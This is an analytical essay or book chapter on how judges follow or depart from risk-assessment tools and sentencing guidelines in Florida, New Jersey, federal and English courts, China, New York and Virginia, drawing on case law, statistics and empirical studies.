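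*Assessing the Implications of a Structured Decision-Making Tool for Recidivism* (Baglivio, Greenwald and Russell, 2015) compared reoffending among 38,117 young people whose placements fell inside or outside the suggested range. The rate was 19.4 per cent inside the range and 38.7 per cent outside it. Young people given the least restrictive placement in their range did best, and those placed above the range did poorly. The researchers worked for the department whose matrix they were testing. *Using a Decision Matrix to Guide Juvenile Dispositions* (Vincent and Lovins, 2015), a commentary published alongside the study, described this matrix as the first to be tested statistically against later offending.

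The figures do not show that placements outside the range caused more offending, because judges and officers may choose to treat the more dangerous children more strictly. Suppose 100 children have the same offence and the same risk level. A judge learns that 20 have close ties to violent older friends, which the matrix does not take into account, and places those 20 above the range. Later, 8 of the 20 reoffend, as do 16 of the other 80. The reoffending rates are then 40 per cent outside the range and 20 per cent inside it, which is close to the real figures and could occur even if the placements had no effect.

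In that example, the higher rate reflects good judgment, because the judge correctly identified the riskier children. The real figures are consistent with this explanation, but also with the explanation that excessive confinement makes children worse. Adjusting for age or criminal record would not show which is right, because the judge's private information is not in the data. The low rate among children with the least restrictive placements is hard to interpret for the same reason, since judges may have reserved those placements for the most promising children.

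The study also measures something slightly different from departures, because a judge can leave the range by following a probation officer's recommendation, or reject the recommendation and stay inside the range. So the results offer only weak support for *E.A.R.* A better defense of the decision is that a child should not face stricter confinement without a reason.

### Whether reasons become formulas

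Judges can satisfy a duty to give reasons with phrases that would fit almost any case. In the case of a child called S.B., the judge rejected a recommendation of probation, citing the seriousness of the offence, the need to protect the community, the child's record and the lack of any prospect of rehabilitation in the community. The appeal court reversed the decision under *E.A.R.* (Florida District Courts of Appeal, 2009). In a similar 2009 case, the department had scored a girl as low risk after a drug charge, but the judge placed her in a residential programme because of the seriousness of the offence and the need to protect the community from such crimes (Florida District Courts of Appeal, 2009).

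The stricter test changed what happened on appeal. In *N.R. v. State* (2009), another decision of the Florida District Courts of Appeal, the state's lawyers conceded that the judge's explanation was no longer good enough. But judges could still meet the first part of the Florida test by rote, copying the statute's descriptions of the levels into every order. The second part is much harder to meet this way, because the explanation has to fit the particular child.

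In New Jersey, the written order in Thomas's case stated that her charges created a presumption of detention and that she had overcome it, but no such presumption applied to her. The order also gave 14 days for the mental health evaluation, although the judge had said 21 at the hearing. Somebody had probably used standard wording meant for a different kind of case, and the mistake came to light when the prosecutor appealed.

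New Jersey judges held 14,016 detention hearings in 2017, and appeal courts could examine only a small share of them. A duty to give written reasons therefore has to influence judges mainly through their expectation that someone might read those reasons. Writing them may also help a judge directly, because when she tries to explain why a defendant needs home detention, she will sometimes notice that she has no good reason to order it.

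### The pull towards the recommendation

A duty to give written reasons only for departures makes it harder for a judge to disagree with the tool than to agree. Under New Jersey's section, a judge who follows the recommendation has nothing extra to write, and no appeal court will send her order back for failing to explain a departure. Together with the protection from blame that Albright described in Kentucky, this gives a hesitant judge good reason to follow the recommendation.

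The extra work of writing reasons will mostly discourage departures about which the judge is only mildly confident. Some of these come from irritation or habit, and losing them is a benefit. Others rest on real but modest information that the algorithm lacks, such as a defendant's new job, which the judge may decide is not worth writing a paragraph about at the end of a long day.

The pressure to follow a recommendation is hardest to justify when the recommendation has little support. In a separate opinion in the Mercedes and Travis cases, Justice Albin pointed out that the legislature presumes release for first-degree robbery, while the framework recommends detention. The Supreme Court had ruled that this recommendation alone could not justify detention, but a judge who released the defendant still had to explain why. Albin called this a "lingering effect" and hoped the court would reconsider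 the framework. His concern was justified because the judge has to defend an outcome that the law already favours.

It is hard to say how strong the effect is. In 2017 New Jersey judges refused 43 per cent of the detention requests they heard (5,973), so the duty did not stop them from releasing people. But this figure includes cases where the recommendation was for release, and it does not show what judges would have done without the duty.

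Pressure to follow the recommendation can also favour either liberty or confinement. In the New Jersey cases of *C.W.*, *Baker*, *Mercedes* and *Thomas*, prosecutors challenged decisions that were more lenient than the recommendation. In the Florida cases, children appealed against decisions that were stricter. Even a lenient departure with good reasons may not free the defendant quickly. Court orders blocked Mercedes's release from August 2017 until the Supreme Court's decision in May 2018, and the justices kept the block in place while the trial judge reconsidered.

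A legislature could reduce the imbalance by requiring a short explanation whether or not the judge follows the recommendation. Wisconsin already has a similar rule for judges who agree with a score. Under *Loomis*, they must name other factors that support the sentence. Writing explanations would take time in New Jersey, where prosecutors file more than a thousand detention motions a month. But the state's Supreme Court found that judges were already making sufficient findings without long hearings, so the extra burden should be small, at least for detention decisions.

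## Limits stated as numbers

Another judge must decide whether a written explanation is good enough, and appeal courts in New Jersey and Florida apply very different standards. A numerical limit looks easier to enforce. Lawmakers have limited how far an individual sentence may depart from the recommended one, and officials have set targets for how often their staff may depart from recommendations.

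The longest test of a numerical limit on judges took place in the American federal courts, where sentencing guidelines bound judges for seventeen years. Like a risk-assessment tool, the guidelines turn recorded facts into points and points into advice, though they recommend punishments rather than predict behaviour.

### The binding ranges

In 1984 Congress created the U.S. Sentencing Commission, partly to reduce wide differences in sentences for similar crimes. Under the guidelines that took effect in 1987, a judge places the offence on one of 43 levels, places the offender in a category for criminal history, and reads a range of months off a table. Congress allowed the top of a range to exceed the bottom by at most six months or 25 per cent, whichever was greater, so a range that began at 10 months could go up to 16 and one that began at 100 months could go up to 125.

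The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendment 836* reprints the original introduction to the guidelines, which explains when a judge could depart from the guideline range. The judge had to find an aggravating or mitigating circumstance "of a kind, or to a degree" that the Commission had not adequately considered. The Commission saw each guideline as covering a "heartland" of typical cases and intended departures for unusual ones. It ruled out a few grounds for departure, such as race, sex and religion, but did not limit the others.

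The Commission had good reason not to write more detailed rules, because past a certain point extra detail would bring back the disparity that Congress wanted to remove. A bank robber may have hidden his gun or brandished it, and tied up a guard or merely pushed him. A table that covered every such difference would require many more findings from the judge, and with each finding two judges would have another chance to treat similar cases differently.

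The Commission expected few departures because it had studied 10,000 pre-sentence reports and built in the factors that had significantly affected earlier sentences. It also planned to collect judges' reasons for departing and use them to define more precisely when departures were proper. In 2003 Congress tightened the system by telling appeal courts to decide afresh whether a departure was justified. Ulmer and Light (2011), summarising the Commission's own research, report that sentencing changed somewhat under the stricter law and moved back towards its earlier pattern after 2005.

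### Why the ranges became advisory

The binding ranges ended because of the constitutional right to a jury, not because anyone had shown that they worked badly. In *Blakely v. Washington* (2004), a man had pleaded guilty to kidnapping under a state system that set a standard range of up to 53 months. The judge gave him 90 months after finding that he had acted with deliberate cruelty. The Supreme Court held that a judge could not exceed the range based on a fact that no jury had found and the defendant had not admitted.

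The Court applied the same reasoning to the federal guidelines in *United States v. Booker* (2005), with an exception for earlier convictions. According to *Rita, Gall and Kimbrough*, a paper on the federal defenders' website, one majority found the violation and a different majority chose the remedy, with Justice Ginsburg in both. The Court made the ranges advisory, though it could have kept them binding and sent the disputed facts to juries. A judge must still calculate the range correctly and take it into account, and an appeal court asks whether the sentence is reasonable.

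### The percentage formula

Some appeal courts then tried to control departures by calculating their size. Brian Gall joined a group selling ecstasy while at university, made more than $30,000 and left after seven months. He gave up drugs, graduated and became a carpenter. Prosecutors charged him three and a half years after he left the group. The guidelines recommended 30 to 37 months in prison, but the judge gave him 36 months of probation. An appeal court called this a 100 per cent reduction and overturned the sentence, holding that only extraordinary circumstances could justify so large a departure.

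In *Gall v. United States* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court restored the sentence and rejected the formula. It objected that percentages exaggerate departures from short sentences. Cutting a sentence from two months to one is a 50 per cent departure, while cutting one from 100 months to 90 is only a 10 per cent departure, although it spares the offender ten times as much prison time. Probation is always a 100 per cent reduction, whether the range was one month or 100 years. The formula also counts probation as no punishment, although Gall could not move house or change jobs without telling his probation officer and sometimes getting permission.

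The other half of the calculation was worse, because nobody knows how to assign a percentage to a reason for departing. The Court asked whether leaving a conspiracy justifies more or less than a 30 per cent reduction, and whether it matters that the offender left years ago. It compared this method to measuring "an inventory of apples by counting oranges". But the Court considered it uncontroversial that a major departure needs a more significant justification than a minor one. A judge can follow that rule without figures, though an appeal court has limited power to enforce it, since it may not overturn a sentence merely because it would have chosen a different one.

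Percentages would work even less well for release conditions. New Jersey's framework recommended one call and one meeting a month for the invented defendant. Level 3, with a call and a meeting every other week, would be about 100 per cent stricter counted by contacts, although it might take only an extra hour or two of his time a month. Home detention with the recommended contacts would be 0 per cent stricter by the same count.

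### How many sentences stay within the range

About half of federal sentences now fall within the recommended range. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentence Imposed Relative to the Guideline Range* gives the share as 48.6 per cent in 2016, 51.4 per cent in 2019, 41.9 per cent in 2022 and 51.5 per cent in 2025. The share was probably higher just after *Booker*, but it was at most 63 per cent, because 37 per cent of sentences in the first months after the ruling were below the range (U.S. Sentencing Commission, 2005).

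Prosecutors request many of the sentences below the guideline range, mostly to reward defendants who give evidence against others or plead guilty quickly. A sentence outside the range therefore often doesn't mean that the judge was resisting the guidelines.

| Sentence in fiscal year 2025 | Share of cases (rounded) |
|---|---|
| Within the range | 51.5% |
| Below the range, with the prosecution's support | 25.2% |
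| Below the range, without it | 18.6% |
| Above the range | 4.8% |

The overall share of sentences within the range also depends heavily on which cases reach the courts. Immigration offences made up 38 per cent of cases in 2025, and judges sentenced 70 per cent of them within the range. The share was 40 per cent for all other cases and 29 per cent for drug trafficking. The rise since 2022 could therefore have come from a larger number of immigration cases, even if no judge became more likely to sentence within the range. Differences between places are harder to explain by the mix of cases. The share was 76 per cent in western Texas, which has many immigration cases, and 12 per cent in northern California.

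The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Booker Report 2012* (2012) compared individual judges. In some districts, judges with caseloads of similar size went below the guideline range without the prosecution's support at similar rates, while in others their rates were very different. The average size of their reductions also varied a good deal, but legislation and Supreme Court rulings did not seem to affect it. If that is right, changing the legal limit mostly affected how often judges left the range and had little effect on how far they went.

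### The end of the list of grounds

Federal lawyers call a sentence outside the guideline range a "departure" only when the guidelines themselves provide the ground for it. They call it a "variance" when the judge relies instead on the general sentencing statute, which requires her to consider matters such as the nature of the offence and the history of the offender. After *Booker*, a judge could usually reach the same sentence either way.

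Judges increasingly chose variances over departures, and the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2025 Amendments in Brief* (2025) traces part of the shift to a 2008 ruling, *Irizarry v. United States*. Under the rules of procedure, a judge must notify the parties before she departs on a ground they have not raised, but the Supreme Court held that this duty does not apply to variances. By fiscal year 2025, 31 per cent of sentences were variances, and less than 2 per cent were departures that the prosecution had not supported.

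The Commission responded by deleting most of the departure provisions, effective 1 November 2025. Judges used to calculate the range, consider the permitted departures and then consider the statutory factors. They now skip the second step. The main surviving provision covers defendants who help the authorities. The Commission says it does not intend the change to affect outcomes, and judges may still rely on any fact that used to support a departure. Figures for the first full year under the new rules will show whether outcomes changed.

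In 1987 the Commission planned to learn from judges' reasons and write an ever more exact list of grounds for departure, but after nearly forty years it deleted the list. The deletion does not prove that such a list is impossible to write, because *Booker* had already taken away the list's binding force. Judges could then reach the same result with less procedure, so they had little reason to keep using it. Kentucky's default had a similar weakness, since a judge could avoid it by finding that the defendant was not low risk.

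### The English duty to follow guidelines

England and Wales kept a binding rule but made it much looser. *Sentencing guidelines*, a chapter of the Sentencing Act 2020, requires every court to follow the relevant guidelines unless it is satisfied that doing so would be contrary to the interests of justice.

The guidelines for an offence usually describe several categories of seriousness, each with its own range, within a wider range for the whole offence. The judge must decide which category the case most resembles to find a starting point, but her sentence only has to fall within the offence range. Suppose the offence range runs from a fine to six years in prison, and the closest category has a range of two to four years. The judge can give five years without breaking the rule, even though that is outside the category range. To give seven, she must be satisfied that following the guideline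 would be contrary to the interests of justice, and she must state her reasons, as the Sentencing Council's *Following these guidelines* points out.

The federal system combined narrow ranges with a narrow test for leaving them, so a great deal depended on whether a case was unusual enough. The English system relies less on its test because most disagreements fit inside the offence range. That test, "the interests of justice", is too vague for a judge to know in advance which cases qualify, but it is useful because it marks the point at which she has to justify her decision.

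### What applies to risk-assessment tools

The English structure would suit release decisions fairly well. A legislature could let a judge choose freely among the levels of monitoring near the recommended one and require her to justify only larger departures, such as detention instead of monthly meetings. This would save time on small departures. It would work only if officials kept the range of free choice for low-risk defendants well short of jail.

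The federal test of a circumstance "of a kind, or to a degree" that the drafters had not considered is easier to apply to the PSA than to the guidelines, because the nine facts the PSA uses are public. A threat to leave the state is a kind of circumstance that the PSA does not count. Jonathan Mercedes, the New Jersey defendant, is an example of a difference in degree, because eight of his nine missed court dates were so old that the PSA gives one point for all eight together. A judge could reasonably give some weight to the seven that add nothing to his score without disputing the formula.

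*Booker* applies less directly to pretrial decisions. It concerned facts that raise a sentence, and juries do not decide bail, so the ruling would not obviously prevent a legislature from binding judges to a pretrial recommendation, though other constitutional protections might. The ruling could still be an obstacle at sentencing if a high score on a tool like Indiana's automatically raised the maximum sentence, because the offender would then serve extra time based on findings about his work and companions that no jury had made.

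Unlike a guideline range, a risk score makes a forecast that later events could prove wrong. Officials can therefore check whether judges who depart from a tool's predictions do better or worse than the tool, and they might base a limit on the results. The Sentencing Commission lacked this basis for a limit.

### Targets for departure rates

Officials who run risk-assessment tools often set a target for how often staff depart from the tool's recommendation. The best-known figure comes from juvenile detention, where intake staff score an arrested child's risk and decide whether to hold him until a court hearing. *Juvenile Detention Risk Assessment* (Steinhart 2006), a guide for the Annie E. Casey Foundation's reform programme, reports that the National Council on Crime and Delinquency proposed a ceiling of 15 per cent for departures stricter than the tool recommends. The foundation's advisers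 generally suggested a maximum of 15 to 20 per cent, without making it a formal limit. Steinhart treats any rate above 25 per cent as a sign that the screening system needs immediate repair.

The ceiling applies only to children whose scores qualify them for release. Suppose staff screen 200 children, of whom 100 qualify for release, and detain 30 of those 100. The departure rate is 30 per cent, twice the 15 per cent ceiling. If managers divided by all 200 children, they would report 15 per cent and think they had met the ceiling.

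Steinhart wants a ceiling because, if staff detain large numbers of low-scoring children, the tool no longer does anything and the programme cannot achieve its aim of reducing unnecessary detention. This explains why a rate of 50 per cent, which he says is not unusual in the early stages, is a problem, but not why the limit should be 15 per cent rather than 10 or 25. The right rate depends on how often staff know something that ought to change the advice. If the tool missed an important circumstance for one child in five, and half of those circumstances were serious enough to justify detention, the right rate would be 10 per cent. Those proportions will differ between places and between tools.

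A high rate can also have causes that have little to do with judgement. Besides staff who defy the system, Steinhart mentions parents who delay collecting their children or refuse to. He recommends that managers record a specific reason for each departure, track who is departing, require a supervisor's approval and improve the alternatives to detention. Recording reasons helps only if they are informative. Voices for Children reports that staff in Nebraska gave the reason for 65.8 per cent of such departures as "other", most often with a note that the child might run away.

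Adult prisons use a similar standard when they assign prisoners to security levels. *Objective Prison Classification* (Hardyman and Austin, 2021), a guide for the National Institute of Corrections, recommends that staff depart from the scored level in 5 to 15 per cent of cases. About half of these departures should move prisoners to a lower level and half to a higher one. Wisconsin's corrections department expects staff to depart from COMPAS in about 10 per cent of cases, which is in the middle of that range.

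The lower limit of 5 per cent is a useful addition, because staff who almost never depart may have stopped thinking about the cases. The equal split between stricter and more lenient departures is a reasonable check on the fear of blame, which pushes staff towards stricter ones. But it is appropriate only if the tool is too strict about as often as it is too lenient. If the tool places too many people in high security, good staff will make mostly lenient departures, and a manager who insisted on an equal split would be asking for stricter departures that the cases don't justify.

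These targets do not limit departures by themselves. The University of New Mexico Institute for Social Research's *Snapshot Analysis of the New Mexico Corrections Department's Prison Population* found that 65 per cent of one group of 688 prisoners scored at the lowest security level, but the department placed only 4 per cent there. Managers can also meet a target without changing anybody's treatment, by putting more children in categories that are detained whatever their score, such as those with certain gun charges, because these detentions do not count as departures. Steinhart warns against putting too many children in these categories.

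### What a judge's departure rate can show

Suppose a court adopts the 15 per cent ceiling for judges, and one judge receives 40 recommendations for release in a month. The ceiling allows her 6 departures, but she makes 8, a rate of 20 per cent. Is this good evidence that she departs too readily?

If each case has a 15 per cent chance of producing a departure, independently of the others, the number of departures follows a binomial distribution, the same pattern as repeated tosses of a weighted coin. Its standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the average, is

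√(40 × 0.15 × 0.85) ≈ 2.3

Eight departures is less than one standard deviation above the expected 6. A judge whose long-run rate was exactly 15 per cent would depart 8 or more times in about a quarter of such months. Even 7 departures would put her over the limit, so in a state with 50 judges like her, about 20 would exceed it each month.

The opposite error is to pass a judge who departs too often. A judge whose long-run rate is 25 per cent, the level at which Steinhart would call for repairs, still has about a 10 per cent chance of making 6 or fewer departures in 40 cases and passing. Both errors become less likely with more cases. If a judge makes 80 departures in 400 cases, her rate is again 20 per cent, but the expected number for a judge at the ceiling is 60, with a standard deviation of about 7. Her total is nearly three standard deviations above that, so chance alone is an unlikely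 explanation.

Small caseloads can also make the federal figures misleading. The U.S. Sentencing Commission noted that some of the judges with the highest or lowest rates of below-range sentences had very few cases, because they were visiting the district or had partly retired. It therefore plotted each judge as a circle sized by number of cases, so that readers would not assume that a rate based on a few sentences showed how a judge usually sentenced.

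Even over a large number of cases, a departure rate shows only how often a judge departs. Her rate may be high because she covers the weekend rota, when police bring in more domestic violence cases and the victims' accounts contain facts that the tool lacks. The rate also does not identify the bad departures. Two judges may each be exactly on target with 6 departures in 40 cases, one because she confirmed that each of the 6 defendants had threatened a witness, and the other because the defendants annoyed her. A third judge who never departs is well under the ceiling but may have missed several obvious errors in the records.

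A judge's departure rate can therefore justify reviewing her files, but it is a poor reason to stop her from departing. If six departures a month were a strict limit, a defendant's liberty could depend on when his case came up. A judge who made her sixth departure on the 27th would have to follow the algorithm's recommendation on the 28th, even if she then learned that the police had confused the defendant with his brother.

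### Chinese alarms for unusual judgments

Chinese courts have built software that statistically compares a judge's decision with earlier ones in a large database. The standard is therefore what other judges have done, rather than a forecast or a table of penalties. The software grew out of a policy of "similar judgments for similar cases". According to the China Justice Observer's *Similar Judgments for Similar Cases* (2019), China's Supreme People's Court promoted this policy between 2014 and 2017 to supervise judges' work more effectively.

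The Diplomat (2019) described an "abnormal judgment warning" that some courts were developing. If a judgment differed significantly from those in similar cases, the system would automatically warn the judge's superiors and prompt them to begin supervising her. At the time, the courts used it mainly to check criminal sentences.

*Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (Luo, 2026) draws on fieldwork and official documents to describe alerts that now appear before a judgment is final, when the draft diverges from earlier rulings or administrative guidelines. The judge must justify the difference to the court's leadership before proceeding, and some systems suggest a correction. Judges must also search for similar cases before they rule, and court authorities often decide what counts as similar. One provincial court described the change as a move from "person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person".

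Like New Jersey's duty to give written reasons, this procedure requires an explanation only from a judge who departs. But a New Jersey judge makes her decision and gives her reasons to the parties, who can appeal. The Chinese judge has to satisfy her superiors first, and the defendant takes no part in that exchange. Luo concludes that the procedure creates a presumption against independent reasoning. That seems a fair description of its likely effect, though Luo gives no figures for how often judges change a draft after an alert. Zhang Linghan, a Chinese law professor quoted by The Decoder, has also criticised the country's court software for limiting judges' discretion and making people dependent on technology.

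The comparison also depends on judgement. The China Justice Observer explains that a judge looking for a similar case has to decide which facts matter and how closely they must match. The software may match two thefts of the same amount, even though one thief stole from an employer and the other from a dying relative. Under these systems, the officials who set up the search may decide whether that difference counts.

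An alarm based on past judgments cannot detect that those judgments were wrong. If courts have been too harsh on a certain offence for years, the first judge to impose a fair sentence will set it off. The alarm may also become more sensitive as judges adapt to it. Suppose similar sentences average 24 months with a standard deviation of 4, and the alarm sounds when a sentence is more than two standard deviations from the average, below 16 months or above 32. Judges who want to avoid trouble stay closer to 24, and after a few years the standard deviation falls to 2. If the court recalculates the limits from the new judgments, they become 20 and 28 months, and a 30-month sentence that would not have set off the alarm before now needs the leadership's approval.

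## How often judges depart, and on what grounds

Most American judges face no warning and no numerical cap when they reject a recommendation, and many reject them often. *Judging Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2020) cites a journalist's 2016 review of more than 1,500 Chicago cases, in which judges rejected a new pretrial tool's advice 85 per cent of the time. In Harris County, Texas, judges departed from recommendations for release as much as 66 per cent of the time. Both figures are far above the 25 per cent at which Steinhart would call for repairs to a juvenile screening system, but whether they are too high depends on why the judges departed.

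### Three grounds for the same order

Suppose a decision framework recommends release for anyone whose risk of misconduct is below 30 per cent, and the tool puts a defendant's risk at 20 per cent. Three judges might still set bail for him, each for a different reason. The first disagrees about the risk, which she puts at 40 per cent because she has heard that he plans to leave the state. The second accepts the estimate but tolerates less risk. She would set bail for anyone above 15 per cent, because she thinks misconduct is worse, or jail less bad, than the officials who wrote the framework did. The third accepts both the estimate and the cut-off, but has an aim other than limiting risk. She feels that a man accused of beating his neighbour should not be released the next morning.

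The court file would show the same departure in each case, although the law treats the grounds differently. Before trial, the third judge is punishing someone who has not been convicted. At sentencing, punishment is part of her job, and she may also have good reasons for mercy unrelated to risk.

### New York City's release recommendations

*Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025), a report from the Data Collaborative for Justice, compares the tool's recommendations with judges' decisions in 251,917 cases from 2021 to 2023. The tool estimates only whether a person will attend court. Staff interview people in the holding cells, check their records and give them 0 to 25 points based on seven facts. Unlike on the PSA, a higher score means a better result for the person, who is considered more likely to attend. The tool then recommends release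 on a promise to return, recommends against such release, or advises the judge to consider all options. Judges cannot depart from the third recommendation because it allows any decision.

| Most serious charge | Departure rate when the tool recommended release on a promise | Departure rate when it recommended against |
|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 70% | 4% |
| Nonviolent felony | 49% | 11% |
| Misdemeanour | 17% | 25% |

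In felony cases, judges nearly always accepted advice to be strict and often rejected advice to be lenient. When they rejected lenient advice in a violent felony case, they set bail or ordered jail more often than they chose supervised release.

The influence of the charge is surprising, because New York law requires judges to choose the conditions needed to secure a person's return to court and does not let them detain someone as a danger to the public. People released on violent felony charges in New York are more likely to return than others. A judge who sets bail because of such a charge may wrongly believe that it predicts flight, or she may be thinking about public safety. The statute gives her little guidance, because since 2022 it has also required her to consider, among other factors, any history of using or possessing a gun and whether the alleged crime caused serious harm. In violent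 felony cases, judges followed only 11 per cent of the recommendations for release when the charge involved firearms or other weapons, compared with 48 per cent when it was assault.

Judges were also less likely to follow a recommendation for release if the person had earlier warrants, a recent conviction, a pending case or no current address. The score already includes these facts, so Goh and colleagues conclude that judges give them too much weight.

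A judge can appear to count a person's warrants and convictions twice even if she gives them exactly the weight that the tool does, because the recommendation for release covers a range of scores. In an earlier test of the tool, 96 per cent of people with the full 25 points attended every court date, compared with 90 per cent of everyone it recommended for release, so the rate for people lower in the range must have been below 90 per cent. A judge who trusted every score but wanted a stricter cut-off would depart mostly in that lower part, where people have warrants and convictions.

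Among people with perfect scores in violent felony cases, judges released only 39 per cent on a promise to return. A stricter cut-off cannot easily explain this, because none of the seven facts counted against these people and few people with that score miss a court date. Something outside the score, most likely the charge, must have mattered more.

Judges also departed from recommendations to release more often for Black and Hispanic defendants than for white defendants. Among people charged with violent felonies, the tool recommended release for 77 or 78 per cent of each group, but judges followed the recommendation for 43 per cent of white defendants, 32 per cent of Hispanic defendants and 26 per cent of Black defendants. Controlling for record, housing, borough and type of charge reduced the gap between Black and white defendants from 17 percentage points to 9. Differences in the exact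 charges, which the researchers did not have, might explain some of the remaining gap, and so might bias.

For nonviolent felonies, judges followed 72 per cent of recommendations for release in the Bronx, 58 per cent in Brooklyn and around 40 per cent in the other three boroughs. Each borough has its own district attorney, whose requests for bail may account for part of the difference. Goh and colleagues also note that they cannot tell how often judges looked at the recommendation. A judge who never reads it will still agree with it in most misdemeanour cases.

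### Differences between individual judges

The RAND study *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) found that 15 per cent of the judges studied followed recommendations for release less than 40 per cent of the time, while 22 per cent followed them more than 70 per cent of the time. A judge's area, age and previous occupation helped to predict how often she followed them, but half of the variation was unrelated to anything the researchers could observe about the judges. As in New York, judges who departed often gave criminal history and the seriousness of the charge more weight than the tool did.

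The judges who followed the tool most released more than three times as many defendants as those who followed it least, yet the defendants assigned to the two groups reoffended at the same rate. Racial gaps in detention were smaller among judges who followed the recommendations more. Anwar and colleagues conclude that if the judges who followed the tool least did so more often, courts could release more people and narrow those gaps without affecting public safety.

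This projection assumes that both groups of judges see similar defendants, and that any extra releases by the stricter judges would turn out like their colleagues' releases. If both assumptions hold, the result reflects badly on the stricter judges' decisions. Jailing more people should prevent at least some crime, whatever the judge's reason. Either the stricter judges were mostly jailing people who would not have reoffended, or time in jail made some defendants more likely to reoffend later.

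### Virginia's tool for keeping people out of prison

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crimes. To free prison beds, the legislature asked a new sentencing commission to identify the lowest-risk 25 per cent of drug and property offenders bound for prison or jail, so that courts could give them an alternative sentence. The commission produced the Nonviolent Risk Assessment, which courts have used statewide since July 2002. It covers people convicted of larceny, fraud or drug offences who have no violent convictions and for whom the state's sentencing guidelines recommend incarceration.

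A prosecutor or probation officer adds up points for factors such as age, sex and criminal record. If the total is below the cut-off, a ticked box on the cover sheet recommends an alternative punishment, such as probation, drug treatment, or a short stay in a local jail instead of state prison. The judge can ignore the recommendation without giving a reason. The commission tested the tool again in 2012 and found that 12 per cent of low-risk drug offenders had a new felony conviction within three years, compared with 44 per cent of those above the cut-off.

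Garrett and Monahan examined the sentences from fiscal year 2016. Of 3,396 offenders whom the tool rated low risk, 42 per cent received an alternative, so judges departed from its recommendation in 58 per cent of these cases. Courts also gave an alternative to 23 per cent of the higher-risk offenders, for whom the tool had not recommended one. Among individual judges, the share of low-risk offenders who received an alternative ranged from 7 to 85 per cent. Small caseloads may explain some of the extremes, but the rates for whole judicial circuits still ranged from 22 to 67 per cent.

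Garrett and Monahan also surveyed all 161 judges who handle felonies in Virginia, and 85 replied. Eight in ten thought that sentences for drug and property offences should take account of the risk of reoffending, but only about half always or almost always considered the tool's result. One compared using the worksheets to consulting psychics. New judges received two slides of training on the tool.

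Seven in ten judges called the local alternatives to prison less than adequate, and three-quarters said that having more alternatives would change their sentences. One judge reported a thirteen-week wait for a first mental health interview. The sentencing records support the judges' accounts, since courts in areas with more treatment gave more sentences without jail. A departure for this reason fits none of the three grounds, because the judge may accept both the tool's assessment of the risk and the legislature's view of what to do about it, but have nowhere to send the offender.

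Six in ten thought judges would grant more alternatives to low-risk offenders if they had to write down a reason for refusing one. Two-thirds opposed such a rule anyway, and several complained about the paperwork.

### What the Virginia tool changed

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, tested whether the tool affected sentences by comparing offenders just above the cut-off with similar offenders just below it. Those just above were 6 percentage points more likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23 per cent longer. The recommendation therefore affected sentences, even though courts followed it in only 44 per cent of cases.

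Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible offenders with ineligible ones before and after July 2002 and found that the tool had no net effect on the chance of incarceration or the length of sentences. Sentences fell by about 7 per cent for the fifth of offenders with the lowest predicted risk and rose by about 10 per cent for the fifth with the highest. Courts seem to have treated the empty box as advice to be strict, although the legislature had meant the tool only to spare people prison. The researchers found no reliable evidence that reoffending fell, and courts appeared to use the tool less over time.

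Age explains part of the disappointing result. Being under 30 added 13 points to an offender's score, while five or more earlier spells in prison or jail added only 9. Judges were reluctant to follow the tool in treating young offenders more harshly. After its introduction, offenders under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated, relative to older offenders, and their sentences grew by about 12 per cent. In a simulation in which courts followed every recommendation, the increases would have been 15 percentage points and 53 per cent.

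In the published version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) describe such systematic departures as "suggestive of alternative objectives". These departures are the best evidence here for the third ground. Young people reoffend more, so a judge who cared only about risk would be stricter with them, but courts have long treated the young as less to blame. Some judges may have underestimated how strongly youth predicts reoffending, and sentencing records alone are not enough to rule that out.

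The researchers found no change in racial gaps across the state, though their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants'. The gap grew in the courts where the tool had the most influence. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same scores. The simulation of full compliance suggested slightly larger racial gaps, but that result was not robust.

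RAND projected the opposite, but the two findings can both be right because the tools differed. New York's tool recommended release at almost the same rate for each racial group, so the gap there came from judges' departures. Virginia's tool was 11 percentage points more likely to rate a white offender low risk than a Black offender facing the same recommended sentence, partly because it originally counted employment and marital status. Following a tool more closely narrows a racial gap if its recommendations differ less by race than judges' own decisions do, and widens the gap if they differ more.

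Many of the Virginia departures may have originated with the lawyers rather than the judge. Nearly nine in ten felony convictions came from guilty pleas, and prosecutors and defence lawyers often agreed the sentence beforehand, though the judge could reject the agreement. Robson (2024), in *Risk Roulette*, a dissertation on lawyers and pretrial tools, objects more generally that research on judges' attitudes neglects the laws and procedures that shape what judges can do with a recommendation.

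### Judges' own accounts

Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed 27 judges in four large American criminal courts and concluded that they use pretrial scores selectively, when the scores help them deal with other pressures, such as lack of time or politics. One judge said he would turn straight to the score when he had not read the file. Under political pressure, a judge admitted citing the score to justify releasing someone whom the victim wanted locked up. When a score was inconvenient, judges would say they were deciding "despite" it.

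Esthappan stresses that judges use scores to justify harsh decisions, but the judge who resisted the victim used one to justify a lenient decision. Albright suggested that scores protected judges in Kentucky from blame in the same way. Fear of blame can also produce stricter departures. Esthappan cites a finding by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang that judges made more of these departures after an unrelated local defendant released by a court was arrested for a violent crime. One defendant's arrest is almost no evidence of the risk that another poses, so these judges had probably become less tolerant of risk.

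A single explanation can also fit more than one ground. One judge in Esthappan's study described a 62-year-old man who had a tenth of a gram of crack cocaine. She dismissed his high score because it rested on a long criminal history. She may have thought that he was no longer likely to reoffend, or that he probably would but that possessing another tenth of a gram would not justify jailing him.

Some judges have no ground for departing from a recommendation because they never noticed it. Pennsylvania introduced a sentencing tool in 2020. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 of the state's judges and several probation officers and sentencing officials. Only two of the judges regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember it changing a decision. Several judges did not know where on the form to look for it. One did not believe that the county had such a tool and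 called a supervising judge during the interview.

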